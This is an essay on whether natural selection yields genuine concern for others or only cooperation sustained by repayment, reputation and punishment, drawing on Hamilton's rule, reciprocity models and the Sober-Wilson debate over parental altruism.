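# Does Selection Produce Concern for Others for Their Own Sake, or Only Cooperation That Depends on Repayment?

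## Two meanings of altruism

In everyday speech, altruism means helping someone for that person's own sake. Evolutionary biologists use the word for behaviour that reduces one organism's expected number of offspring and increases another's, whether or not the helper has any motives. Philosophers since Plato have disputed whether people ever help out of anything but self-interest, and biologists since Darwin have asked how natural selection, which spreads the traits of whoever leaves the most offspring, could produce creatures that give something up for others. Both debates raise the question of whether agents that selection has led to help one another care about each other or help because they benefit from it. The question now arises for artificial agents too, since developers can select them for how well they cooperate.

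Two farmers each spend a day every autumn helping a neighbour with the harvest. One wants the neighbour to do well. The other wants a day's work in return, and knows that people in the village talk about those who refuse. While the arrangement lasts, both work the same number of days. They behave differently once the return stops mattering, whether because the neighbour is about to move away, because nobody will ever find out who helped, or because a farmer has bought a combine harvester and no longer needs anyone's labour. If the machine also makes that farmer rich enough to ignore village opinion, nobody can reward the farmer for helping or punish the farmer for refusing.

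An observer can therefore infer little about the motive from the help alone. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* (2015) gives the example of theft: a purely selfish person may leave other people's property alone for fear of prison, and so look altruistic. Even the example of the farmer with the combine is an imperfect test, because a rich farmer who mildly wishes the neighbour well may still prefer a day off, and one who helped only to be repaid may keep helping for years out of habit.

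### Fitness and motive

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's. Samir Okasha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator and so draw its attention to themselves. A monkey that kept quiet would hear the others' warnings and run less risk, so the puzzle for biologists is why selection has not removed the callers.

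An organism can be an evolutionary altruist without having a mind. In *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?*, the philosopher Sober (1988) imagines a plant that leaches an insecticide into the soil. The chemical protects neighbouring plants that spend no energy making it, so the plant that makes it is less fit than they are. Sober also points out that whether an organism counts as an altruist depends on which organisms it competes with. One that gives each neighbour one unit of benefit is altruistic if the others give nothing, but selfish if they give two.

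Help that brings a sufficient return falls outside the definition. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers coined the term "reciprocal altruism" for helping a partner who is likely to return the favour, but such a helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime. Sober gives the example of a population of beavers in which those that build the dam kill any beaver that tries to use it without building. The builders benefit one another, but they are also fitter than the shirkers, so selection among individuals is enough to keep them building.

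Psychological altruism is behaviour motivated at least partly by a terminal concern for another's well-being, meaning a desire for that well-being for its own sake. Neither kind of altruism entails the other. The leaching plant is an evolutionary altruist with no psychology. A mother who acts out of love for her child is a psychological altruist, but her care is not evolutionarily altruistic because it typically increases the number of her offspring that survive. In a more extreme example from Sober, someone gives a friend a volume of Beethoven sonatas out of pure kindness, and the friend becomes so absorbed in practising the piano that they don't have children. The gift is altruistic in the everyday sense, but it lowers the recipient's fitness.

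We cannot infer concern from parental behaviour in animals generally. A mother bear risks her life for her cubs, and people sometimes call this altruism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on altruism notes that this usage does not imply that she acts for the cubs' sake.

### Terminal and instrumental desires

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, explains what it means to want something for its own sake using an account of practical reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In this account, a desire combines with a belief and causes a further desire, which combines with another belief and causes a third. The process continues until the agent wants to do something simple enough to do directly, and does it.

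The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses coffee to illustrate how one desire leads to another. Someone wants an espresso and believes that the bar on Main Street is the best place to get one, so she wants to go there. Her desire to go there is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she expects that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. If she hears that the bar has closed, she no longer wants to go there, but she still wants coffee and looks for it elsewhere. Not every desire can be instrumental, because the chain of desires would then go back forever or form a circle. The chain must start with desires that no such reasoning produced. Philosophers call these ultimate desires, and they are called terminal desires in this report.

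The example of the closed coffee bar shows why a change in power matters so much. The second farmer wants to help the neighbour because of a belief that the neighbour will help in return. Without that belief, the farmer would lose the reason for wanting to help, just as the closure removed the reason for wanting to go to Main Street. The first farmer's wish to help does not depend on expecting help in return.

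Psychological egoism is the view that all terminal desires are self-interested. According to its best-known form, hedonism, the only terminal desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. An egoist can agree that a mother wants her child to be well, but would say she wants this only because the child's misery would make her miserable. The opposing view is that many terminal desires are selfish but some are not.

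Whether a desire is altruistic depends on what it is for, not on whose desire it is. So the fact that everybody acts on their own desires doesn't show that everybody is selfish. A sincere wish for another's good doesn't prove altruism either, because a person may want that good only as a means to something else. In an ordinary sale, the buyer really does want the seller to have the money, but only as a means of getting the goods. Sober addresses both of these mistaken arguments.

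Egoism could be false without altruism being true. Bishop Joseph Butler noticed in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer, which is neither self-interest nor concern for the enemy. Someone might also want to do their duty for its own sake. That person could keep helping others after any prospect of repayment had gone, so continued help would not by itself prove concern for the person helped.

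### Two senses of "ultimate"

Philosophers call terminal desires "ultimate", but biologists use that word for something else. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) explain that in biology an ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation concerns how it works. The ultimate explanation for why parents feed their young is that parents who did so left more descendants. The proximate explanation concerns what happens in a parent at feeding time, including any desire the parent has, whether terminal or instrumental.

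Confusing the two senses makes every evolved motive look selfish. A mother's care evolved because it spreads her genes, but it does not follow that she ultimately wants to spread her genes, or that her love is self-interest in disguise. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in the spirit of that mistaken inference in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Why a motive evolved can be very different from what it aims at, as in the many birds that feed whatever sits in their nest. This habit could spread because the occupants are usually the bird's own young. The bird need not be able to tell relatives from strangers, which is why it will also feed a cuckoo that hatches there.

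Selection might even have produced concern because concern gets the child fed. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that a parent who cares about the child directly would be more reliable than one who cares only about her own feelings. Whether they are right is a substantial question, but describing parental care in terms of its ultimate causes cannot prove them wrong.

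Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends abandoning "ultimate cause" because the term conflates two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and one between a mechanism and its function. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, would keep "ultimate" and "proximate" but use them only for kinds of explanation. He discusses research on people who pay to punish cheats even when they can expect nothing back. The researchers build evolutionary models to find out how such a disposition could have spread, and scan brains to find out what motive lies behind it. Even a completely successful model could leave the motive unknown.

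The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argued in 2019 that we should also ask how a desire came about. If someone learned to want others to flourish because wanting it brought rewards, they still call the result altruism, though of a "non-classical" kind because its history is partly egoistic. But a desire learned through rewards may either persist or fade without them. For predicting what an agent will do once the rewards stop, the desire's history therefore seems less important than whether the desire still depends on them.

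### The donation game and Hamilton's rule

The simplest model of helping is the donation game, in which a player can give another a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to themselves. Suppose *c* = 1, *b* = 3, and both players have the chance to give. If both help, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither helps, each gets nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the partner does, a player is better off by 1 if they don't help. So in a one-shot game, where the players never meet again, a player who cares only about their own payoff will not help. Two such players get nothing, though each would have had 2 if both had helped.

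Now suppose the payoffs are changes in fitness and helping is a trait that offspring inherit. A helper's average payoff is 3 times the chance that its partner is a helper, minus 1. A non-helper's is 3 times the chance that its own partner is a helper. If pairs form at random, the two chances are equal, so helpers average 1 less than non-helpers. Helpers do better only if their chance of having a helper as a partner exceeds that of non-helpers by more than 1/3. The tendency of like to meet like is called assortment. Without it or some form of repayment, helping dies out in this model.

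Families supply assortment. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r*, the relatedness of helper and recipient, is the probability that they share copies of a gene from a common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2. A sister who pays 1 to give her brother 3 satisfies the rule, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. The brother has an even chance of carrying a copy of her helping gene by descent, and otherwise carries it no more often than anyone else would. With a full cousin, *r* is 1/8 and the same act comes to 0.375, so a gene for it would not spread. Help to a cousin has to be worth more than eight times its cost.

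Whether the sister is an altruist also depends on the definition. Sober and Wilson define evolutionary altruism by individual fitness, the actor's own expected offspring. Hers falls by 1, so she is an altruist. Stich defines it by inclusive fitness, which adds to the actor's own fitness her effects on her relatives' fitness, each weighted by *r*. Hers changes by −1 + 1.5, a gain of 0.5, so she is not. The definitions differ most over sterile worker ants, which leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce. They are extreme altruists by individual fitness, but not altruists at all by inclusive fitness if Hamilton's rule explains their behaviour. Parental care is not altruism by either definition, because surviving children also count towards the parent's individual fitness. Stich prefers his definition partly because it makes this easy to see. Its drawback, as Sober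 and Wilson remark, is that anyone who calls all help that raises inclusive fitness "really selfish" ends up keeping the word "altruistic" for behaviour that could never evolve. Hamilton used the individual definition, as do many later biologists, and this report follows them.

Group selection adds competition between groups: a group with many altruists may outgrow one with few, even though altruists do worse than selfish members within each group. Sober gives an example of two groups of a hundred. One has 99 altruists with a fitness of 3 and one selfish member with a fitness of 4, while the other has 99 selfish members with a fitness of 2 and one altruist with a fitness of 1. Across both groups, altruists average about 3 and selfish individuals about 2. This advantage lasts only if groups keep splitting and founding new ones before selfish members take over. Modern group selection models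 are mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's in most if not all cases.

None of these quantities describes a motive. The sister could feed her brother because she loves him, or she could feed whoever grew up beside her without caring about him, and *r*, *b* and *c* would be the same. Helping can also spread through repayment, but that does not settle the motive either, since a creature that profits from returned favours need not be helping for the profit. One open question is therefore whether selection favours terminal concern or an expectation of return, when both can produce the same help. Another is whether the help would continue if the helper no longer needed anything from those it helps and they could no longer punish it for stopping.

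## Cooperation that depends on repayment, reputation and punishment

A player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to help in a one-shot donation game, but most dealings between people are not one-shot games. The same two people may meet again, others may hear how one of them behaved, or someone may punish a refusal to help. Any of these can give a selfish player a reason to help. Game theorists have worked out how likely repayment or exposure must be to make helping worthwhile for such a player, and when the reason to help disappears.

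### Repayment by the same partner

Trivers argued in 1971 that unrelated individuals could evolve to help each other, through what is now called direct reciprocity, if they met repeatedly and could stop helping those who gave nothing back. In one of his examples, a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying unless somebody jumps in, and a rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning with him. If the two men later swap places and the favour is returned, each has exchanged a one-in-two risk of death for a risk of about one in ten. The difficulty is explaining why the man who was saved first would ever take his turn as rescuer.

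A selfish man would help someone if refusing meant losing enough help later on. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton analysed this incentive in 1981. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated game of the same kind as the donation game. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won both of his tournaments. It helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, because it is never the first to refuse. It won on total points because most of its partners ended up cooperating.

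Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *w*, and that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. A player facing tit-for-tat considers refusing once and then going back to helping. Refusing saves 1 now. If there is another round, the partner refuses in it, and the player misses a benefit of 3. After that both help again. The refusal therefore saves 1 and costs 3*w* on average, so it does not pay as long as *w* is at least 1/3. For other costs and benefits the condition is

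*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, refusing in every round earns no more than cooperating if *w*, the chance of meeting again, is at least 1/3. A relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round. Someone who always refuses gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. If *w* is 1/2, the relationship lasts two rounds, and cooperating earns 4 against the refuser's 3. If *w* is 1/5, it lasts 1.25 rounds, and cooperating earns 2.5, which is less than the refuser's 3. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) puts this condition on *w* next to Hamilton's rule, which has the same form with relatedness in place of *w*.

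A high enough *w* keeps cooperation going but does not start it. If everyone else always refuses, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is also stable. With a little assortment, however, tit-for-tat can spread. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players paired together earn an average of 20 each over an average of ten rounds, while one who meets a refuser loses 1. A few tit-for-tat players among many refusers therefore do better than the refusers if more than one in 21 of their partners also plays tit-for-tat. Unconditional helpers needed far more assortment because refusers could exploit them in every round.

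Mistakes cause tit-for-tat more trouble. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally refuses to help, the other refuses in the next round, and the two take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. Nowak describes two strategies that cope better. One is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a refusal and helps anyway with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or 2/3 in the example. When another round is almost certain, this is the most forgiving a player can be without making refusal profitable. A refusal then meets retaliation one time in three, so the refuser loses an average of 1/3 × 3 = 1, exactly what refusing saved.

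The other strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one refuses by accident. That player gets 3 and refuses again, while the partner, who has just lost 1, switches to refusing. Both then get nothing, so both switch back to helping. Because they recover after a single round of mutual refusal, two such players can cooperate almost without interruption. But a win-stay, lose-shift player will exploit a partner who always helps. After an accidental refusal, the player gets 3 and keeps refusing for as long as the partner keeps helping.

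### Reputation

Direct reciprocity requires that the two players meet again and that each has something the other wants. But people also help strangers who will never be able to repay them. Under indirect reciprocity, the return comes from third parties, who treat someone better because they know that person has helped others. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to a money economy in which reputation is the currency.

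Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 with a rule called image scoring. Each player has a public score between −5 and 5. In every round, a randomly chosen donor can help a randomly chosen recipient, and the donor's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. Each donor has a threshold, which is the lowest score a recipient can have and still get help. Donors with a threshold of −5 help everybody, those with a threshold above 5 help nobody, and those with a threshold of 0 help players who have helped at least as often as they have refused.

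A simpler version, with only good and bad reputations, gives a condition that matches the one for direct reciprocity. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be refusers. In a population of cooperators, a player who is once a donor and once a recipient earns 3 − 1 = 2. A lone refuser never pays the cost but receives help only from donors who do not know about the refusals, and so earns 3(1 − *q*). Cooperating pays better if *q* is above 1/3, or in general if

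*q* > *c*/*b*.

Nowak and Sigmund's simulations did not reach a stable state when offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy. Populations of discriminating donors cooperated for long periods. But while nearly everyone was helping, donors with very low thresholds, who helped almost anyone, did just as well as the discriminating ones and became more common by chance. Once these donors were common, individuals who refused to help still received help, so they spread until discriminating donors took over again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

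In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out another flaw in image scoring. The rule only works if donors withhold help from known refusers, but a donor who does so loses a point, just like one who refuses a generous person. A selfish donor should therefore look after their own score and ignore the recipient's. If donors do that, a bad score no longer reduces the help anyone receives.

Later models deal with this by taking account of whom the donor refused. The economist Robert Sugden had already described such a rule in 1986, under the name of "standing". Refusing someone in good standing costs a donor their own good standing, but refusing someone in bad standing does not. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated selection both within and between groups and found that a stricter norm emerged. Under stern-judging, a donor earns a good reputation by refusing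 a bad recipient and a bad one by helping them. The norms differ only in how they treat dealings with people of bad reputation:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Score rises | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Score falls | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Score rises | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Score falls | No change | Good |

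Theorists have since searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) discusses eight such norms, known as the "leading eight". When a whole population has adopted one of them, nearly everyone cooperates. Unlike image scoring, all eight let a donor with a good reputation keep it after refusing to help a recipient with a bad one.

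Under these norms, whether a refusal is justified depends on the recipient's record and not on the donor's motive. A donor who refuses a cheat on principle ends up with the same reputation as one who is glad of an excuse to keep the money.

### Paying to punish

Withholding help works less well in groups. If ten households share an irrigation ditch and one never helps to clear it, the others cannot let the ditch silt up without also hurting those who did their share. They can fine the shirker, but collecting the fine takes time and can start a quarrel. The other households benefit from the fine whether or not they help to collect it.

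The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this problem in an experiment published in 2002. Students played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 money units and decided how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the contributor, for a total of 1.6. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 32 units instead of 20. But a player earned 12 units more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others gave.

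The students played six rounds of this game without punishment and six with it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had given and could then reduce another player's earnings by 3 units for every 1 unit they paid. Nobody received the money taken. The other three members could spend 4 units between them to wipe out the 12 units that a complete free rider had gained. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that no two players met twice.

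Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round, and in the final round about three quarters of the players gave 5 units or less. With punishment, contributions rose, and more than three quarters gave at least 15 in the final round. But Sigmund notes in *Punish or perish?* (2007) that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because both the fees and the fines came out of the players' earnings. He expects the balance to improve over time, since punishment becomes rare once most people contribute. Researchers who later added costly punishment to a repeated game found that people cooperated more but earned no more on average.

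About 84 per cent of the players paid to punish at least once, and in roughly three quarters of cases someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. They got no money back. If a fine led a free rider to give more in later rounds, the benefit went only to groups that the punisher would never join. Fehr and Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" and attributed it to anger at free riders. The label describes the effect on later groups better than the motive. Like Butler's vengeful person, an angry player may want the free rider to suffer without any concern for the strangers who benefit.

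Selection should work against people who pay these fees. Once punishers are common and nearly everyone contributes, a player who contributes but never punishes does as well as a punisher, and does better whenever a free rider turns up. Game theorists call this player a second-order free rider. If such players replace the punishers, nobody is left to deter people from failing to contribute. Sigmund explains that punishers also have trouble getting established, because a few punishers among many free riders would have to pay to punish almost everyone they met. Punishing people who fail to punish raises the same problem, because someone has to pay for that punishment too, and he reports that experiments had found no evidence that people do it.

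Reputation can reduce what people spend on enforcement. In one experiment that Sigmund describes, players alternated between a group project in which they could fine one another and rounds in which they could help one another individually. This let them sanction free riders at no cost by refusing to help them. They spent less on fines, aimed them more at free riders, and got a larger increase in contributions for the money they spent. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2025) went further by modeling players whose reputations suffer if they fail to punish. Reciprocators in the model help when someone has just helped them, help others with good reputations, and punish those with bad ones. Someone who helps everybody, including those who refuse to help, gets a bad reputation and is punished too.

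Without punishment, a mixed population in this model settles at a reciprocator share of (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*), or one half when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and the rest are refusers. Punishment raises that share. If helping is valuable enough and fines hurt their targets enough relative to what punishers lose by imposing them, punishment also raises everyone's average payoff, contrary to the usual view that it is wasteful. But the model assumes that everyone can see everyone else's reputation and that nobody misjudges anyone. Even with punishment, a population that starts with too few reciprocators ends up with none.

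### Why a known last round matters

If the players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had all been selfish, none of them would have punished, because punishing cost them money and brought nothing back. Knowing that nobody would punish, they would not have contributed either. This reasoning, which starts from the final decision and works back to the first, is called backward induction.

If two selfish players know they will play the donation game exactly ten times, neither will ever help the other. In round ten, both refuse because no later round remains in which to reward help or retaliate for a refusal. In round nine, each knows the other will refuse in round ten whatever happens now, so helping cannot bring any help later, and both refuse again. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Both players earn nothing, although they could have earned 20 each, and the result would be the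 same if they knew the game would last a thousand rounds.

The argument does not apply when the end is uncertain. If each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, a player never knows that the partner will have no chance to respond. For this reason, Sigmund notes, experimenters usually avoid telling players which round will be the last. The argument depends on when the responses stop, which can be before the players part. If both know that after some date one of them will be unable to return help or withhold it, the last round before that date works like round ten, even if they go on meeting for years.

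The argument also requires both players to be certain that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way. Suppose two rounds remain and a selfish player thinks the partner may play tit-for-tat to the end. Helping now means giving up 1 to gain 3 in the last round if the partner does so, which is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 1/3. In longer games, a much smaller chance is enough. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that selfish players may cooperate until near the end if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is a genuine reciprocator. Even a selfish player then has a reason to act like a reciprocator, because revealing their selfishness early would end the cooperation.

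Something like a last-round effect could occur in organisms that cannot reason. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that this might be why some bacteria live harmlessly in the gut but contribute to dangerous infections when a wound perforates it. A badly wounded host may soon die, so the bacteria gain less by remaining harmless. Selection could favour bacteria that become harmful in response to the wound, even though they cannot foresee the host's death.

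### What the folk theorem leaves open

If the future matters enough, repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other patterns of play. This general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, when players are likely enough to keep meeting and can observe what the others do, almost any pattern can be stable if it gives each player more on average than the others could hold that player down to. Each player keeps to the pattern because they would lose more from the others' response than they would gain by departing from it.

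In the donation game a player can always avoid a loss by never helping, so any pattern of helping that gives both players more than zero on average can be stable. Both might help in every round, or only in every other round. The pattern can also be very unequal. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and Ann helps in every round while Ben helps in only two rounds out of five. Over five rounds Ann receives 6 and pays 5, for a gain of 1, while Ben receives 15 and pays 2, for a gain of 13. If either breaks this pattern, the other stops helping for good. Ann gains much less than Ben, but she would do worse by ending the arrangement, so both keep to it if they expect to go on meeting for long enough. It is also stable for neither player ever to help.

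The theorem does not predict which of these patterns two players will end up in. That may depend on what they expect of each other, on custom, or on who can hold out longer in a dispute. Costly punishment widens the range further, because players who can impose losses on others can make them accept less than they would get if left alone. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups." A group can use the same fines to keep its members clearing the ditch or to enforce a useless dress code.

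### Stable behaviour and motive

All of these results concern which behaviour is stable under given payoffs, whether the payoffs are offspring, money or points in a tournament. The condition *w* ≥ *c*/*b* is the same whether tit-for-tat comes from a calculation, a habit or a few lines of code, and the program that won Axelrod's tournaments had no desires. Red-winged blackbirds behave similarly, whether or not they understand repayment. When researchers placed stuffed crows beside the birds' nests, males helped to defend their neighbours' nests, but did less for neighbours that had reduced their own help.

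The models therefore show that selfishness can be enough to sustain cooperation, not that people who cooperate are selfish. Two close friends who want each other to do well will also help each other round after round. Someone who refuses to help a cheat need not be selfish either. They may care less about the cheat after being betrayed, or they may care about the people the cheat would exploit next.

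The models are more useful for finding situations in which different motives would lead to different behaviour. In the last round of a donation game where the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, a player who cares only about their own payoff refuses to help. A player who also cares about the partner's payoff, giving it a weight *a* relative to their own, values helping at 3*a* − 1. They help if *a* is above 1/3, even though no repayment can follow, so backward induction need not undo cooperation between two such players. Help in a round that both players know is the last is therefore better evidence of concern than any amount of earlier help, although a sense of duty or a habit formed in earlier rounds could also produce it.

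## The argument that selection would favour caring for its own sake

Human parents look after their children for years, even though a newborn can neither repay nor punish them. The reason this care evolved does not tell us what a mother wants when she feeds her baby at night. Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* that she probably wants the baby to do well for its own sake, because that desire would make her care more reliable. If they are right, selection has at least once produced terminal concern for someone with no power to demand it.

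### The steps of the argument

Sober and Wilson reason as follows:

1. Human children need a great deal of help for a long time, so selection has favoured whatever makes parents provide it.
2. Parents provide this help because of desires they have, including a desire for their children to do well.
3. That desire could be terminal, or parents could have it only as a means to pleasure and the avoidance of pain. They could also have desires of both kinds, each of which leads them to help.
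4. Which of these arrangements evolved depends on which were available in ancestral populations, how reliably each produces care, and how much energy each takes to build and run.
5. Terminal concern was about as likely to be available as hedonism, and there is no reason to think it takes more energy.
6. Terminal concern produces care more reliably.

They conclude that human parents probably have some terminal concern for their children as well as a desire for their own pleasure.

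Sober and Wilson picked parental care because selection almost certainly shaped it, and because it is not usually altruistic in the evolutionary sense, which let them leave aside the dispute over whether evolutionary altruism exists. They picked hedonism as the rival because they considered it the hardest form of egoism to refute.

In *Altruism*, a review of the book, Sesardic (1999) summarises the book's reason for thinking that terminal concern was available for selection to act on. A hedonist parent already has beliefs about her child and a desire for the child to do well, so turning her into an altruist would only require reorganising these beliefs and desires. Since hedonism and altruism are roughly equal in availability and energy use, the case for altruism depends on its being more reliable.

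### Three kinds of parent

Stich describes the competing mechanisms in more detail than Sober and Wilson did, because he thinks debates about psychological processes often depend on the details. In all three of his versions, a mother whose child has a fever comes to believe that the child needs help, works out that medicine is the best way to help, and gives the child some. She also wants to do whatever will help the child most, but the versions differ in where that desire comes from.

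In the altruistic version, the desire to do what will help most is terminal, and no further desire lies behind it.

In the version Stich calls future-pain hedonism, the mother's only terminal desire is to maximise her pleasure and minimise her pain. She also believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't do what most helps her child. That belief and her desire to avoid pain together make her want to help.

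In current-pain hedonism, she has the same terminal desire, but the belief that her child needs help makes her feel bad straight away. She notices the feeling and knows that the child's fever is the reason. She wants to help because she believes that doing what is most helpful will stop the feeling.

A visiting doctor would see each mother give the same dose at the same time. The mothers would behave differently only if something went wrong in the hedonist's chain of feelings and beliefs. Sober and Wilson offered four reasons to prefer a mechanism without that chain, or at least one that did not depend on it alone.

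### Feelings, strength and spare mechanisms

A mother who helps her child in order to end her own distress will help only if believing the child is ill distresses her. Sober and Wilson thought it very unlikely that the belief would distress her every time. An altruistic mother would help even when it did not.

Stich agrees that the link between belief and feeling will sometimes fail, but says selection has produced many mechanisms with the same weakness. People who believe they are in danger feel afraid, and the fear leads them to protect themselves. They could in principle have had a terminal desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, with no need for fear. Since fear evolved anyway, Sober and Wilson would have to explain why parental care should be different. Fear does have a further benefit, preparing the body to run or fight, which may outweigh an occasional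 failure. Still, the example shows that a mechanism can evolve without being the most reliable one imaginable. Stich adds that the problem does not arise for a mother who acts to avoid future pain, since she needs only a belief about how she will feel later.

The hedonist's feelings also have to be strong enough. Sober and Wilson remark that the pleasure of seeing one's children do well must exceed that of eating chocolate ice cream, and that getting the amounts right might take "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear requires the same adjustment, and that selection produced it. Someone who meets a tiger must fear it much more than stubbing a toe while running away. The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to him that altruists have a similar problem, because an altruistic mother's desire to help her child must usually outweigh her other terminal desires. So the need to get strengths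 right gives neither mechanism a clear advantage.

Sober and Wilson also argued that a parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives would help more reliably than a pure hedonist, much as a spacecraft with a backup system is safer than one without. If each motive alone would make a parent help nine times out of ten, and the two fail independently, a parent with both would fail to help only one time in a hundred.

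But a backup has drawbacks, and organisms often do without one. Stich mentions people with damaged hearts or livers, who have no spare, and the space shuttle *Columbia*, whose loss showed that engineers also leave crucial systems without backups. In the example, a second motive raises the chance of help from 0.90 to 0.99. Whether it would evolve depends on whether the benefit of that extra 0.09 outweighs the drawbacks of having a second motive, and Sober and Wilson did not show that it does. The value of a backup also does not favour altruism in particular, because it would be a reason to add hedonism to a purely altruistic parent.

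### What happens when the hedonist learns

The remaining argument concerns learning, and Stich takes it much more seriously. A hedonist might look after her children because she expects this to give her the most pleasure and the least pain, and then find that it doesn't. People tend to lose interest in a means that keeps failing, so if she can learn from experience, she should become less inclined to do so. Sober and Wilson wrote that her desire to help would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

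Stich thinks they put this too simply. If the medicine fails and the mother still feels bad, she may decide that she chose the wrong medicine and still believe that helping her child would relieve her distress. But he accepts that they have found a weakness in hedonism. Both of his hedonist mothers depend on a belief about how helping affects their feelings, and a run of bad luck, a cynical friend or a theory of human nature from a book might undermine that belief.

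If a mother helps her child only to relieve her own distress, losing the belief that helping affects her feelings would be much worse than occasionally failing to feel distress. If her distress fails to appear one time in twenty, she still helps the other nineteen times. Without the belief, she loses her desire to help and would help only by accident. An altruistic mother avoids this danger because her desire to help does not depend on any belief about her own feelings.

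### A belief that evidence cannot change

Stich calls this a powerful argument, but he rejects it because the link between helping and feeling need not be an ordinary belief. People can form or abandon an ordinary belief by reasoning from almost anything else they believe. Cognitive scientists and philosophers have described belief-like states that are much harder to change and that people usually can't detect by introspection. Stich named these "sub-doxastic states" in 1978, meaning states below the level of belief.

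His best-known example is grammar. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, people speak and understand sentences by applying rules that most of them could not state. A speaker can believe a completely mistaken theory of these rules and still speak as before, because the theory has no effect on the rules. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have proposed that children are born with certain assumptions about how objects behave. Many people later learn theories that contradict these assumptions, but if Carey and Spelke are right, the assumptions remain and still affect how adults perform in experiments.

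A state of this kind can still play a part in reasoning. Suppose a mother has the fixed assumption that she will feel bad if she doesn't do what most helps her child. Combined with her desire to avoid pain, this assumption makes her want to help, as an ordinary belief would, but neither bad luck nor the cynical friend can remove it. She wants to help as steadily as the altruist does, although only for the sake of her own feelings.

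If both mothers help equally reliably, selection for reliability cannot favour one over the other. Selection would have produced something very like Sober and Wilson's unalterable illusion, and Stich notes that a false assumption can raise fitness. He concludes only that the argument gives no evidence that parents are altruists, not that they are hedonists.

His reply assumes that this mother's desire to help is instrumental, which he considers the natural description because she wants to help only as a way of satisfying another desire. A defender of Sober and Wilson could answer that a desire is instrumental only if the agent has it because of something she believes, and that a state so cut off from the rest of her thinking is not a belief. However we classify the desire, a parent who had it would go on helping after learning that helping no longer did her any good.

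The reply also works better for one form of hedonism than for the other. In one, the mother is already distressed and has a fixed assumption that helping will end her distress. But a glass of wine might end it too, and if drinking wine is less trouble than nursing a sick child, a hedonist should choose the wine. In the other, she assumes that she will feel bad unless she helps, which rules out any alternative to helping. So the reply requires both that selection fix a connection between helping and relief and that the mother be unable to discover an easier way to get relief.

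### The same assumptions as the experiments

Sober and Wilson hoped that evolutionary theory could decide between egoism and altruism, which philosophers and psychologists had not managed to do. They doubted that the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy and helping, or others like them, could settle the question. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, objects that the evolutionary argument and the experiments rest on the same everyday generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to action. He thinks Sober and Wilson were confused in defending the evolutionary argument while rejecting the experiments.

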